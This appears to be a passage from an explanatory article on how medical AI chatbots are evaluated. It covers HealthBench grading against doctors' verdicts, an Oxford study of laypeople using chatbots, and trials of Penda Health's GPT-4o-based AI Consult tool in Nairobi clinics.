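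A doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so disagreement did not come mainly from some doctors being stricter than others. The odds that doctors disagreed more than doubled when a conversation was ambiguous or left out information they needed. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because Borgohain and Mariathas could not identify a cause for most of it.

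Agreement with doctors does not guarantee accuracy. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI research neglects what happens to patients. They looked at 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two doctors and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| | Both doctors found no error | Doctors split | Both doctors found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 found no error | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
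| GPT-4.1 found an error | 221 | 208 | 205 |

By these counts, GPT-4.1 agreed with a doctor 79% of the time, and the two doctors agreed with each other 75% of the time. But most answers passed, so a lenient judge would agree with most verdicts. When one doctor found an error, the other doctor passed the answer 58% of the time, and GPT-4.1 passed it 71% of the time. Even when both doctors found an error, GPT-4.1 passed more than half of the answers.

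The doctors may have been wrong in some of these cases, and nobody checked. Kaul and Khurshid show that the counts don't establish whether GPT-4.1 or the doctors were right more often. If the shared verdict was right whenever all three agreed, GPT-4.1 could have been right every time and the doctors 79% of the time, or GPT-4.1 66% of the time and the doctors 88%.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations that clinicians started, according to *MDIA* (2026). Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for answers written by doctors and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. In October 2026, the top score in AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* was 69.2, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.2.

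These scores are based on points, so a score of 69.2 does not mean that 30.8% of the answers were wrong. Doctors may score badly on criteria that other doctors wrote because busy doctors write short answers and leave things out, some of which may not matter to the patient.

Kaul and Khurshid also found that about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions came from a guideline or similar document. Doctors seem to follow guidelines only 55 to 60% of the time. They probably depart from them sometimes because their knowledge is outdated, but at other times because they rightly judge that the guideline doesn't fit the patient.

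In one example, an 87-year-old woman had swollen feet, a side effect of one of her heart drugs. A second drug, which she took for the swelling, was making her potassium deficiency worse. Her doctor stopped the first drug and reduced the second, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that relies on guidelines, recommended increasing the second drug. The doctor's plan looks better, but nobody knows how she would have done on the chatbot's plan.

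### When the public asks

Chatbots also have to give good advice when the person talking to them isn't a doctor. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes how a team led by Oxford's Andrew Bean tested this with nearly 1,300 people. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, then said what the condition might be and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or their normal methods, which for most people meant a search engine.

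Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People using search tools identified the condition more often, over 40% of the time, and the chatbots did not help people choose the right action either.

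People left out details or gave them to the chatbot a few at a time, and small differences in wording could change its advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain, with a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that "the worst headache ever" had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

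One of the researchers explains in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants did not always notice it or remember it when they answered. The replies also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants had little basis for choosing between them.

Communication problems lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points for naming the condition but only 12 for choosing what to do. Choosing the right action probably matters more for health, because someone who goes to hospital in time can be diagnosed there. On their own, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time, so better communication would still have left many choices wrong.

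The models dated from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people working from a written description, whereas a real patient has more to report but may be frightened or in pain. Doctors supplied the correct answers, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about health.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a later study of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions. Researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, which avoided the communication problem. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It did better when the description included test results or vital signs such as heart rate.

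Patients' ratings may not reveal such mistakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated some models' medical answers clearly higher than others, while ten laypeople rated them all about the same. The groups were tiny, but the result fits the experiments in which people rated good and bad financial advice almost equally.

### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Clinicians are better able to judge a model's advice, but it can still mislead them, as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found in an experiment with 46 doctors whose work included skin problems. A larger study tested a tool that comments on clinicians' decisions during real visits.

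Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the notes as a clinician writes them, but the clinician still makes every decision. The tool shows a green light if it finds no concerns, a yellow light with optional advice, or a red light with a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.

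*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics where Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in that group, compared with about 35% in the group without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with about 57%.

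The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their chance-corrected agreement was only fair, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This kind of disagreement makes real differences harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced a false one.

More seriously, the doctors rating the visits saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and the largest improvement was in recording the patient's history. Part of the apparent fall in errors may therefore reflect better records of similar care. When OpenAI's models rated the visits, their ratings showed an even larger fall in treatment errors, 19 to 22%, perhaps because another model had helped to shape the notes.

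At first, clinicians ignored many of the warnings. Between 35 and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its results. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in this period, a change that could easily be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore reflects both the tool and the coaching.

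### Could the follow-up calls have shown a benefit?

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A gap this large would often occur by chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

The calls produced too few answers to reliably detect a plausible benefit. If treatment errors caused every failure to recover, preventing 13% of the errors would lower the rate of failure to recover from 4.3% to about 3.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would have needed answers from roughly 20,000 patients in each group, but it had fewer than 8,000. Some patients stay ill despite good treatment, so the real benefit is probably smaller, unless the tool was especially good at preventing the most harmful errors.

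The observed rate was also 3.8%, so the result is consistent with both no benefit and the largest benefit one could expect under these assumptions.

The doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet nearly everyone who answered a follow-up call a week later felt better. Many of those errors must have made little difference by then. Some may do harm later, and unnecessary antibiotics can harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria, which no follow-up call would detect.

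Patients' behaviour was an even less reliable guide. Of the patients whom doctors judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content when they got the medicines they felt they needed, whether or not they needed them. If Penda had measured quality by how often patients sought care elsewhere, it would have rated inappropriate prescribing as better care.

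### The randomised trial of 2026

A separate trial of AI Consult followed patients much more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and lost contact with very few of them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports the results.

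The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two doctors who did not know which group a patient was in decided whether each event counted, so the outcome still depended partly on expert judgement.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could suggest that fewer patients in the AI group had them, when the raw number was slightly higher.

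The adjustment probably mattered so much because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The adjustment is reasonable, but an estimate that changes direction because of it is weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but few people would expect comments on a clinician's notes to halve that rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

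Doctors' ratings were again much more favourable. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and judged diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better with AI Consult. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, so a weak effect on patients could reflect how clinicians used the tool as much as the advice itself.

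### Crediting the advice for a recovery

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, and about 980 would have done well without it, then about 985 do well with it, and only about one good outcome in 200 is due to the tool. Nobody can identify those outcomes without knowing how the same patients would have done without the tool. The tool might also have helped ten patients and harmed five, which would give the same total.

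The advice sometimes has a visible effect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heartbeat and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. The tool very probably led to the diagnosis that day, but another clinician might have found the defect at his next visit, before it did any harm.

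In the earlier Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to AI Consult. The tool had produced several red warnings that the clinician could not see. Reviewers thought that following them might have prevented the death, but they could not know.

Comparing the outcomes of patients who received different advice does not show whether the advice was good. Even if all of a chatbot's advice is right, people advised to go to hospital will die more often than people advised to stay at home, because they were sicker to begin with. Treatment also varies among people who receive the same advice, since clinicians change the plan and patients stop taking their medicines. A randomised trial makes the groups similar on average, but treatment still varies within each group. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering the advice in a particular setting,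 and it needs many patients to do so.

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on real treatments and their outcomes, from both patient records and randomised experiments. They found that about 89% of 789 published evaluations of language models that dealt with treatment did not use patients' outcomes as the ground truth. More data on treatments and their outcomes would help, particularly from experiments. But a model rewarded whenever a patient recovered would also be rewarded for most of its bad advice, because most patients in primary care recover. It might also learn from ordinary records that strong drugs are harmful, because doctors give them to the sickest patients.

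A trial with 139,000 people would also take more than three years at the rate Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients, and the model would be long out of date by then. Their trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and OpenAI had released several better models by the time the results appeared.
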